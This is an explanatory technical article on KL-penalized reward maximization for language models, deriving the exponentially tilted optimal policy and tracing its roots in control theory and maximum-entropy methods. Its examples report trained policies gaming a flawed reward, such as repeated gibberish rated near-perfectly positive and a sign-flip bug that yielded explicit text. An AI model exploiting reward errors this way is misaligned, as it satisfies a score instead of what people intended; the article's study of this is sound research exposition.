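# KL-regularized reward maximization and its closed-form optimal policy

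## Why is a KL penalty added to the reward?

KL-regularized reward maximization trains a language model that already writes competently to maximize the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from human judgments, and researchers now also apply it to mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. Unlike most objectives in deep learning, this one has an exact solution, which is the starting model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

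### Policies, rewards and a small example

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x). We can therefore treat the model as a single distribution over complete responses, which makes the mathematics much simpler. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy.

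A reward function r(x,y) assigns a number to each response y given a prompt x. In RLHF, this number comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained to predict human choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries a person would pick. Human choices were noisy; on a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. A reward model isn't needed when answers can be checked. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as sources of reward, and the reward is then often 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

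The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model used to measure how far the policy moves during training. It is usually the model from just before reward training. Stiennon and colleagues used a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses is enough to follow most of the argument:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
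| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference policy's mean reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and it produces the best response only one time in ten.

### What maximizing the reward alone would do

Suppose the only aim is to maximize expected reward. Expected reward is the average of the responses' rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest reward of any response. It reaches that maximum only when the policy puts all its probability on responses with the highest reward. In the example, moving any probability from A or B to C raises the expected reward, so the best policy always answers C, for a mean reward of 2.

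Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie for the top score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from the problems of a faulty reward and poor search, because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible response equally often. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity under reward maximization in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code.

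If the reward really is perfect, one might want only the single best output for a task such as translation or summarization. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this view, but they give two reasons to prefer a model with a full distribution. It provides a measure of its own uncertainty, and methods that use the whole distribution often improve on the single most likely output. The second reason seems weaker, because a model's most likely output need not be the one with the highest reward, and the highest-reward output would be hard to improve on if the reward were perfect. The case for a full distribution is clearer in open-ended writing, where a model that gives everyone who asks for a poem the same poem is plainly worse than the model it replaced.

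In practice the reward is imperfect, and the result can be worse than one good answer repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books, using as reward the log odds, according to a sentiment classifier, that the text was positive. In the paper's samples from a run without a penalty, the model continued three unrelated passages with nearly the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive. Collapse and reward error both occurred in this run, so we can't tell from it how much damage each caused, but it shows that unreadable text can receive a high score.

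### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The remedy needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The policy that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = log 10, or about 2.30 nats. A policy that gives each of the three responses probability 1/3 has log ratios of −0.59 for A, 0.11 for B and 1.20 for C, which average 0.24 nats.

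A single log ratio can be negative, as the value for A shows, but the average under π, which is the KL divergence, cannot. Setting t = π_ref/π in the inequality log t ≤ t − 1 and averaging under π gives −KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Σ_y (π_ref − π), where the sum runs over the responses that π can produce. Over those responses, π sums to one and π_ref sums to at most one, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if the two policies agree on every response.

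Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence. For the even policy, the swapped divergence is 0.20 nats instead of 0.24. For the policy that always answers C, it is infinite, because the reference often gives A and the new policy never does. In the direction used here, the penalty stays finite when the new policy abandons responses that the reference favors, but becomes infinite when it produces a response to which the reference assigns zero probability.

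The objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π, and training averages J over prompts. The positive number β is the penalty strength. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as a price on movement away from the reference, which is a better picture than the word "constraint" that many papers use. No limit on distance appears in the formula; a policy can go as far as the extra reward pays for. With β = 1, staying at the reference scores 0.5 in the example. Always answering C scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, worse than not training at all. The even policy has a mean reward of 1 and scores 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, which beats both.

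Since β converts nats into units of reward, interpreting its value requires knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy. When they set β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles, each nat of KL divergence therefore subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward.

Both terms of J are averages over the same policy, so they combine into one:

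J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ].

This is an ordinary expected reward, except that a response's reward is lowered if the policy has made that response more likely than before and raised if the policy has made it less likely. For the even policy at β = 1, the modified rewards are 0.59 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.80 for C, and their average is again 0.76. C no longer has the highest reward, because its probability has already more than tripled. Because the modified reward changes with the policy, the objective avoids the collapse described in the previous section, even though it is also written as an expected reward.

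Programmers also implement the penalty in this rewritten form. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the training code can apply each token's share of the penalty to that token. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the code usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and applies the penalty throughout.

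### From melodies to human feedback

Control theorists studied this objective, under the name KL control, before it was applied to language. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trace that work to 2007 and add the idea of using a network already trained on data as the policy to stay near. They trained one network on melodies from 30,000 songs, wrote a reward from rules of music theory, and maximized E[r]/c − KL. Multiplying by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β. The original network repeated notes too often, with 63 percent of its notes falling in excessively repeated stretches. After training, the figure was close to zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison model trained only on the musical rules drifted until the original network rated its notes about as probable as random choices among the 38 available actions.

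Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using a reward learned from people who picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred the trained model to the original in 88 percent of cases when the goal was cheerful text and 86 percent when it was vivid description. The researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for the first task and 6 for the second. A policy that draws from the reference but keeps only responses from a set with total probability p has a divergence of log(1/p), so 10 nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 22,000. In many cases, a divergence of 10 nats is still too small for the policy to collapse onto a single response. For example, the continuations were 24 tokens long, and a policy that always produced the same one would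 have a divergence of 16.6 nats if each of its tokens had reference probability one half.

Stiennon and colleagues used the same modified reward to train larger models to summarize. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries. By the time *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restated the objective, it was standard in the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF.

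### The reasons offered for the penalty

Papers in this line give much the same justifications, in varying combinations: the penalty keeps the text fluent, keeps the outputs diverse, and keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. The first two correspond to separate parts of the formula. Splitting the logarithm gives

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y|x)] + H(π),

where H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is. The first part favors responses that the reference finds probable, which for a competent language model means fluent and relevant ones. The entropy favors variety.

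The penalty needs both the β log π_ref term and the entropy term. Adding only β log π_ref to the reward gives each response a fixed total, so the optimal policy again collapses onto a single response, though a different one. At β = 1, the totals in the example are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so the best policy always answers B. Adding only entropy encourages variety but doesn't keep the policy close to the reference. When Ziegler and colleagues ran their sentiment experiment with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the model produced more varied gibberish with the same near-perfect score. The experimental evidence that the entropy term is needed for diversity is a little less clear than the algebra. Jaques and colleagues also tested a version without the entropy term, and listeners liked its melodies about as well as those from the best version trained with it. However,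 Jaques and colleagues generated the melodies by sampling at random according to the network's estimated values, which restored some of the variety that the objective had left out.

The KL penalty can supply requirements, such as fluency, that the reward deliberately leaves out. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to judge how happy or vivid a continuation was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the model close to the reference policy. A bug in their code showed that the penalty kept the text fluent but did little else. The bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still held the model near natural language. Because labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, in readable prose, whatever the prompt.

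The remaining reason for the penalty is that the reward model learns from a limited range of text, often samples from the reference policy. As the new policy moves away from the reference, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Rafailov et al. all list preventing this among the penalty's purposes. Another approach is to collect fresh human judgments on the current policy's output during training, which Ziegler et al. found helped with summarization but made little difference to the style tasks. It is less clear whether the penalty in fact limits the harm from a wrong reward, and a small KL divergence alone does not show that it does.

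This last reason is somewhat weaker when a checker computes the reward, because there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, and practice is divided as a result. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes training with 0/1 rewards and keeps the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the penalized objective as the standard one for such rewards but, following other recent work, mostly sets β to zero. The argument about collapse also changes, because with a 0/1 reward every correct response ties for the top score. Without the penalty, any distribution over correct responses is therefore optimal, whether it covers a thousand different solutions or repeats a single one.

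## Why is the best policy the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward?

With the penalty in place, the objective has exactly one best policy for each prompt, even when thousands of responses tie for the top score. That policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

To get the optimal policy, we multiply each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then divide by the partition function Z(x) so that the new probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting, so the result is called the tilted policy. With a 0/1 reward, every correct response gets the same factor, exp(1/β). Correct responses therefore gain probability as a group but keep their relative proportions. If the reference model produces one correct solution ten times as often as another, the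 optimal policy does too.

### Folding the reward into the logarithm

The shortest proof needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Rafailov and colleagues give it in an appendix. We can treat each prompt separately, because a policy that is free to be any distribution for every prompt maximizes the average of J by maximizing J prompt by prompt. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

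J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ],

with y drawn from π. Taking −β outside the average gives

J(π) = −β E[ log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Now r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside it:

J(π) = −β E[ log ( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities in the denominator are not probabilities, since they sum to Z and not to one. By the definition of the tilted policy, each of them equals Z π*(y), so

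J(π) = −β E[ log ( π(y) / (Z π*(y)) ) ].

Z is the same for every response and does not depend on π, so it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term now depends on π. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum value is β log Z. Balancing reward against distance from the reference is therefore equivalent to minimizing distance from π*.

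### The same answer from calculus

The algebra is quick, but it works by producing the answer and then checking it. Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus method for maximizing under a constraint, lead to the exponential without a guess. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, a method for adapting a language model's answers to individual users, write out this version. The constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier λ enforces it:

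L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ (Σ_y π(y) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β − λ.

The left-hand side is the modified reward from the previous section, and the right-hand side is the same for every response, so all responses have equal modified rewards at the optimum. If one response had a higher modified reward than another, moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would raise the objective. For example, suppose β = 1 and the policy gives each of the three example responses probability 1/3. Moving a little probability from A, which has the lowest modified reward, to B, which has the highest, would raise the objective.

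Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, and the constraint fixes the constant at 1/Z. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. Each doubling of a response's probability lowers its modified reward by the same amount, β log 2, so equal increases in reward multiply the probability by equal factors.

The derivative condition might mark a minimum, and it covers only responses that keep some probability, so the best policy might still drop a few. Yu and colleagues rule out a minimum by noting that J is strictly concave in π, which makes a policy that satisfies the condition for every response the only maximizer. The best policy also can't drop a response, because as a response's probability falls toward zero, its log ratio goes to minus infinity and its modified reward rises without limit, so returning a little probability to it increases J.

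Calculus finds the best policy but gives no measure of how bad the others are. The algebraic identity does, since subtracting J(π) from the maximum leaves

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

This equation holds exactly, even for policies far from the optimum. Tomihari and Sato (2026) use it in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, where the reward is the log probability that the reference model gives to a response. The tilted policy is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized. They wanted to know whether a policy that nearly maximizes the objective also nearly matches the tilted policy on other measures, such as the share of mathematics problems solved. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. A policy whose objective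 falls short by ε therefore differs from π* by at most √(ε/(2β)) on the probability of any event, including a correct answer. This guarantee weakens as β shrinks, and when β is small, a policy can come very close to the best objective value and still behave quite differently from π*.

### The three-response example at β = 1

With β = 1, each response's factor is the exponential of its reward:

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
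|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

The products sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.5 under the reference to about 1.06. The KL divergence is about 0.297 nats, so the objective is about 0.768, which equals log 2.154, as the identity requires.

C now appears about one time in three instead of one in ten, but B is still more likely. B started with three times C's probability, and C's extra point of reward multiplies its probability relative to B's by only 2.718. So the optimal policy can give the highest probability to a response that does not have the highest reward.

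We can check the identity on the even policy. Its objective is 0.7595, which is 0.0080 below the maximum of 0.7675. Its divergence from the tilted policy should match that shortfall, and it does: the log ratios of the even policy to the tilted one are 0.180 for A, −0.127 for B and −0.029 for C, and they average 0.0080. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any event differ by at most 0.063. The largest actual difference is 0.055, on the probability of A. For the policy that always answers C, the divergence from π* is log(1/0.343), or 1.07 nats, and subtracting that from the maximum of 0.77 gives the −0.30 found earlier.

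### What the result assumes

β must be positive. At β = 0 the derivation divides by zero, and the problem reduces to maximizing reward alone. For negative β the algebra still holds, but −β KL(π‖π*) is positive for every policy other than π*, so π* is the worst policy.

**Z must be finite.** Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z is always finite when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit. A cap on response length makes the number of responses finite. A 0/1 reward has an upper limit, and it keeps Z between 1 and exp(1/β). If the reward has no upper limit, Z can be infinite, and the objective then has no finite maximum. This case matters when the reward is wrong.

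**The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses.** Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption by optimizing over a general class of policies that isn't tied to any set of parameters. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters and uses the same ones for all prompts, so it may be unable to represent π*. The identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*) averaged over prompts.

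**The policy can't use responses that the reference rules out.** If π_ref(y|x) is zero, then π*(y|x) is zero too, whatever the reward, and any policy that produces y has an infinite penalty. Conversely, every response with a positive reference probability and a finite reward keeps some probability. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so outright exclusion is rare, and what matters in practice is how much reward an unlikely response needs. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

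π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β).

In the example, C starts at one sixth of A's probability, and the factor exp(2), or 7.39, raises it to 1.23 times A's. By the same formula, a response that starts out e²⁰ (roughly 500 million) times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by 20β. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news, 20β is 2, or two standard deviations on their reward scale. The penalty is in this sense weaker than it looks, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

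### Shifting and scaling the reward

The ratio formula depends on the rewards only through the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt cannot change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by showing that adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Adding 5 to the three rewards in the example raises Z from 2.154 to about 320 and the best value of the objective by 5, but the probabilities stay at 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The constant can also differ between prompts, so a reward model that scores all answers to easy questions too high by one fixed amount, and all answers to hard questions too low by another, has the same optimal policy as one without that bias.

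Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c, because the exponent becomes c r/β. For example, rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 give the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1. So when Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model, setting the mean had no effect on the optimum, but setting the variance helped determine the effect of their β.

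### Free energy and two dual formulas

The exponential form is much older than language models. In statistical physics, a system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimizes its free energy, which is its average energy minus the temperature times its entropy. This distribution, called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/temperature). If we read energy as negative reward and temperature as β, it is the tilted policy for a reference that gives all responses equal probability.

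Probability theory has the version with a general reference, the Gibbs variational principle. For a function f on responses, it reads

log E_ref[exp f(y)] = max over π of { E_π[f(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref) },

where E_ref and E_π are averages under the reference and under π. Setting f = r/β and multiplying by β turns this into the statement that the best value of J is β log Z. A companion result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, exchanges the roles of π and f:

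KL(π‖π_ref) = sup over f of { E_π[f(y)] − log E_ref[exp f(y)] },

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which the expression may approach without reaching.

Both formulas come from one inequality, E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp f], which is the identity for J with its last term dropped. Fixing f and finding the π that makes the two sides equal gives the Gibbs principle, while fixing π and finding such an f gives the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The course notes *Variational Characterizations* connect the two through the Legendre transform, which maps a convex function to its dual, and Rodríguez Gálvez also presents them as dual to each other. The MIT lecture notes *Extremization of mutual information* use the Donsker–Varadhan formula to prove that KL divergence is convex. J is a linear function of π minus β times that divergence, so it is concave, though the Lagrange argument needed it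 to be strictly concave.

### How control theorists reached the formula

Control theorists came to the same exponential from a practical difficulty. The equation for the best way to steer a noisy system is nonlinear and, in many dimensions, very hard to solve. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied systems in which the steering force enters linearly and costs an amount proportional to its square. He showed that taking a logarithm of the cost makes the equation linear, a transformation he traces back to Schrödinger. The lowest achievable expected cost from a given starting point is then

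−λ log E[exp(−cost/λ)],

where the average runs over the paths the system would take with no steering at all. This is β log Z with the sign reversed. The unsteered system is the reference, the cost of a path (leaving out the price of steering) is its negative reward, and λ is β. Kappen read the expression as a free energy with λ as the temperature.

In Kappen's problem, unlike with language models, λ can't be chosen freely. His method works only when noise and control act in the same directions and control is penalized less where the noise is larger, and λ is the constant that relates the noise to this penalty. He illustrates the effect of noise with a spider walking home past a lake. The spider takes the short route over a narrow bridge when sober, but when drunk it does better to walk around the lake, because a random sway on the bridge would put it in the water.

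Kappen's penalty is a squared force, which does not look like a KL divergence. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov established the connection in 2012, using a theorem about how the probabilities of random paths change when a steering force acts on them. By then Todorov had a formulation with the divergence in plain sight. In the problem that Todorov (2007), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, set up, a system jumps at random among a finite number of states. The controller may rescale the jump probabilities however it likes, provided they still sum to one and no impossible jump becomes possible, and it pays the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Using Lagrange multipliers, Todorov found that the best probability of jumping from state i to state j is

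p_ij exp(−v(j)) / Σ_k p_ik exp(−v(k)),

where p_ij is the uncontrolled probability and v(j) is the lowest expected total cost from state j onward. This is the tilted policy at β = 1, with −v(j) as the reward for arriving at j. The exponent has to include all later costs because a jump affects everything that follows. For whole responses, treated as single choices, the question does not arise, but it returns when a model has to choose one token at a time.

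The closed form also made the problem easier to solve. Todorov's equation for the best cost, v, is linear when written in terms of exp(−v), so he could approximate shortest paths through a network by solving an eigenvalue problem.

### Matching behavior and capping the divergence

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from observed behavior rather than a reward, aiming to predict what people do from a small number of examples. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, look for the most random policy whose average features (measured quantities such as position or speed) match those of the demonstrations. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated long-run value. Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing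 KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the uniform distribution takes the place of the reference model. The method is useful because real demonstrations are rarely optimal. Given five noisy, imperfect trajectories of a simulated hovering helicopter, it produced a controller that did better than the demonstrations, while a method that assumed optimal behavior performed poorly.

*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) replaced the penalty with a cap, ε, on the KL divergence from the observed data. The method maximizes expected return under this cap because robot learners that jump to whatever worked best in past trials tend to settle too early on a mediocre strategy. The new policy is the data distribution multiplied by exp(δ/η), then normalized for each state, where δ measures how much better an action turned out than the state's estimated value and η plays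 the role of β. The user sets ε, and the algorithm finds η by solving a second, easier minimization problem. In the running example, a cap of 0.297 nats would give η = 1 and the same policy as before.

The experiments in that paper also illustrate how much the learned policy depends on the starting distribution. In simulated table tennis, where the policy chose among ready-made strokes, a system that began with a success rate of about 24 percent could stall at about 39 percent, while better starting policies reached up to about 59 percent. A method that reweights existing data should show some dependence of this kind, although repeated updates from limited samples could also cause it.

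### One identity behind these results

Penalizing divergence, capping it and matching an average look like different problems. Dymetman shows how closely they are related by considering every tilt of the reference at once. Let p_λ be the distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)), and let A(λ) be the logarithm of its normalizing constant. Then λ = 0 gives the reference and λ = 1/β gives π*. For two members of this family, the log of the ratio p_a(y)/p_b(y) is a constant plus (a − b) r(y). Averaging it under any policy π gives

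KL(π‖p_b) − KL(π‖p_a) = A(b) − A(a) + (a − b) E_π[r].

Setting a = 0 and b = 1/β, then multiplying by β and rearranging, recovers J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The identity also explains why a cap or a matched average leads to the same exponential. Suppose a policy π has the same mean reward as π*. Applying the identity to both policies and subtracting makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

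KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_ref).

Dymetman calls this a Pythagorean theorem because the divergences add like the squared sides of a right triangle. So no policy with the same mean reward as π* has a smaller divergence from the reference. In the example, a policy could also reach a mean reward of 1.064 by never answering B and giving C a probability of 0.532. Its divergence from the reference would be 0.773 nats, the sum of the tilted policy's 0.297 nats and the 0.476 nats that separate the two policies. Minimizing the divergence at a fixed mean reward, as Ziebart and colleagues do with a uniform reference and more features, therefore leads to the same family of distributions as capping the divergence or penalizing it.

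Dymetman concludes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results independently, which seems a little strong. Jaques and colleagues already cited the control literature in 2016, when they trained their melody network, and Rafailov and colleagues present the closed form as following from prior work.

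## What does the strength of the penalty do to the optimal policy?

A smaller β lowers the penalty on each nat of divergence, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference and achieves a higher expected reward. The math is simplest in terms of λ = 1/β and the previous section's p_λ, the distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)). A(λ) is the logarithm of its normalizing constant. As λ grows from zero, p_λ moves away from the reference and passes through the optimal policy for every β.

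### How fast reward and divergence rise

The derivative of A is the mean reward under p_λ, which we can call μ:

A′(λ) = Σ_y π_ref(y) r(y) exp(λ r(y)) / exp(A(λ)) = Σ_y p_λ(y) r(y) = μ(λ).

To see how μ itself changes, note that log p_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − A(λ), which has derivative r(y) − μ. A small increase in λ therefore raises the probability of every response that scores above the current average and lowers the probability of every response below it. The mean reward changes at the rate

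μ′(λ) = Σ_y p_λ(y) (r(y) − μ) r(y) = E[r²] − μ²,

which is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy.

The KL divergence is the average of log p_λ(y)/π_ref(y), or λμ − A(λ). Its derivative is μ + λμ′ − μ, which is λ times the same variance. Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an exponential family, and these derivatives are standard results about such families. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies them to KL-penalized training. For the three-response example they give:

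| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 0.02 |
| limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0 |

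Variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the mean reward. As β falls in the example, the variance first grows because C becomes more probable, then shrinks as C takes up most of the probability. By β = 0.2, the mean reward is almost at its maximum.

Dividing one rate by the other gives dμ/dKL = 1/λ = β. At the optimum, a small increase in divergence would therefore raise the mean reward by β per nat, which equals the penalty per nat. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.52 and the divergence by 0.76 nats. The average gain is 0.68 per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

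### Why a cap gives the same policies as a penalty

Suppose we drop the penalty and maximize the mean reward subject to a limit K on the KL divergence. Take the β whose tilted policy has a divergence of exactly K, and let μ be its mean reward. Since that policy maximizes J, any other policy π satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ μ + β (KL(π‖π_ref) − K).

If π stays within the limit, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so π cannot earn more than μ. The tilted policy therefore solves the capped problem too. The divergence rises continuously with λ, so each limit between zero and the ceiling in the last row of the table corresponds to a different β.

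On a graph of mean reward against KL divergence, the tilted policies trace a curve, called the reward–KL frontier, that no policy can lie above. The inequality describes a straight line of slope β that touches the frontier at the tilted policy and has every other policy on or below it. Setting a penalty β therefore selects the point where the frontier has slope β, while a cap selects a point by its divergence. Ziegler and colleagues also aimed for a particular divergence, adjusting β during training to hold it near 10 nats.

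Doubling every reward changes the policy that a fixed β selects, but not the policy that a fixed cap on the divergence selects. A single β also tends to allow more divergence on prompts where the rewards vary more, while applying the same cap to each prompt separately allows the same amount on every prompt. A cap on the average divergence across prompts is again equivalent to a single β.

### The square-root rule near the reference

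Close to the reference, the variance has barely moved from its starting value σ², the variance of the reward under π_ref. Treating it as constant, the two derivatives integrate to

reward gained ≈ λσ², KL ≈ λ²σ²/2.

Eliminating λ leaves

reward gained ≈ σ √(2 KL).

Doubling the gain thus takes four times the divergence. Going from 0 to 0.01 nats adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the mean reward, while going from 1 to 1.01 nats adds only 0.007. The standard deviation σ appears because tilting can only use differences in reward that already exist among the reference's responses.

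In the example, σ is 0.67. At β = 1, the rule predicts a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. At β = 0.5, it predicts 0.98, and the true gain is 1.09. The rule is exact when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance.

The rule can be badly wrong when success is rare. Suppose the reward is pass/fail and the reference policy passes one time in a hundred, so σ is about 0.1. A policy that always passes is 4.6 nats from the reference. The rule predicts that moving this far raises the pass rate by 0.30, but the true gain is 0.99. By Pinsker's inequality, the pass rate cannot rise by more than √(KL/2) at any distance. Both results concern exact optima, and whether rewards measured during training follow a square root is an empirical question.

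### Very strong and very weak penalties

As β grows, r/β goes to zero for every response, the exponential factors all approach 1, and the tilted policy returns to the reference.

In the opposite limit, as β goes to zero, the optimal policy becomes the reference restricted to its top-scoring responses and rescaled to sum to one. Dividing each factor exp(r(y)/β) by the largest one changes nothing after normalization. A response whose reward is d below the top then has the factor exp(−d/β), which vanishes as β goes to zero. Responses with the top reward have a factor of 1, so they keep their reference probabilities relative to one another. The limiting policy's divergence from the reference is −log of the total reference probability of those responses, or −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats in the example.

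With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on passing as β approaches 0. This limit also has a Bayesian interpretation, and Dymetman calls it the filtered model. We could sample from it by drawing from the reference and discarding failures. When β is exactly 0, all mixtures of correct responses are equally optimal. Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the mixture closest to the reference.

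Pass/fail rewards also make β easier to interpret, because the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). To reach a pass rate of 90 percent, a model that starts at 10 percent needs a β of about 0.23. A model that starts at 50 percent needs a β twice as large, and one that starts at 90 percent needs no training. Dymetman argues that researchers should choose a target pass rate and compute β from it, since the same β produces such different pass rates for weak and strong models. This requires an estimate of the starting pass rate, which researchers can get from a batch of samples when passing isn't too rare.

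### Does diversity survive?

The previous section's ratio formula lets us compare any two responses:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that the loss of variety after reinforcement learning comes from the objective itself. They call a policy diverse if it gives every high-reward response a high probability, and they find two reasons why the optimal policy often isn't diverse.

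A weak penalty turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by exp(10), or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. Two poems that a reward model scores at 0.8 and 0.9 may be equally good to any reader, but the optimal policy would in practice never write the lower-scoring one.

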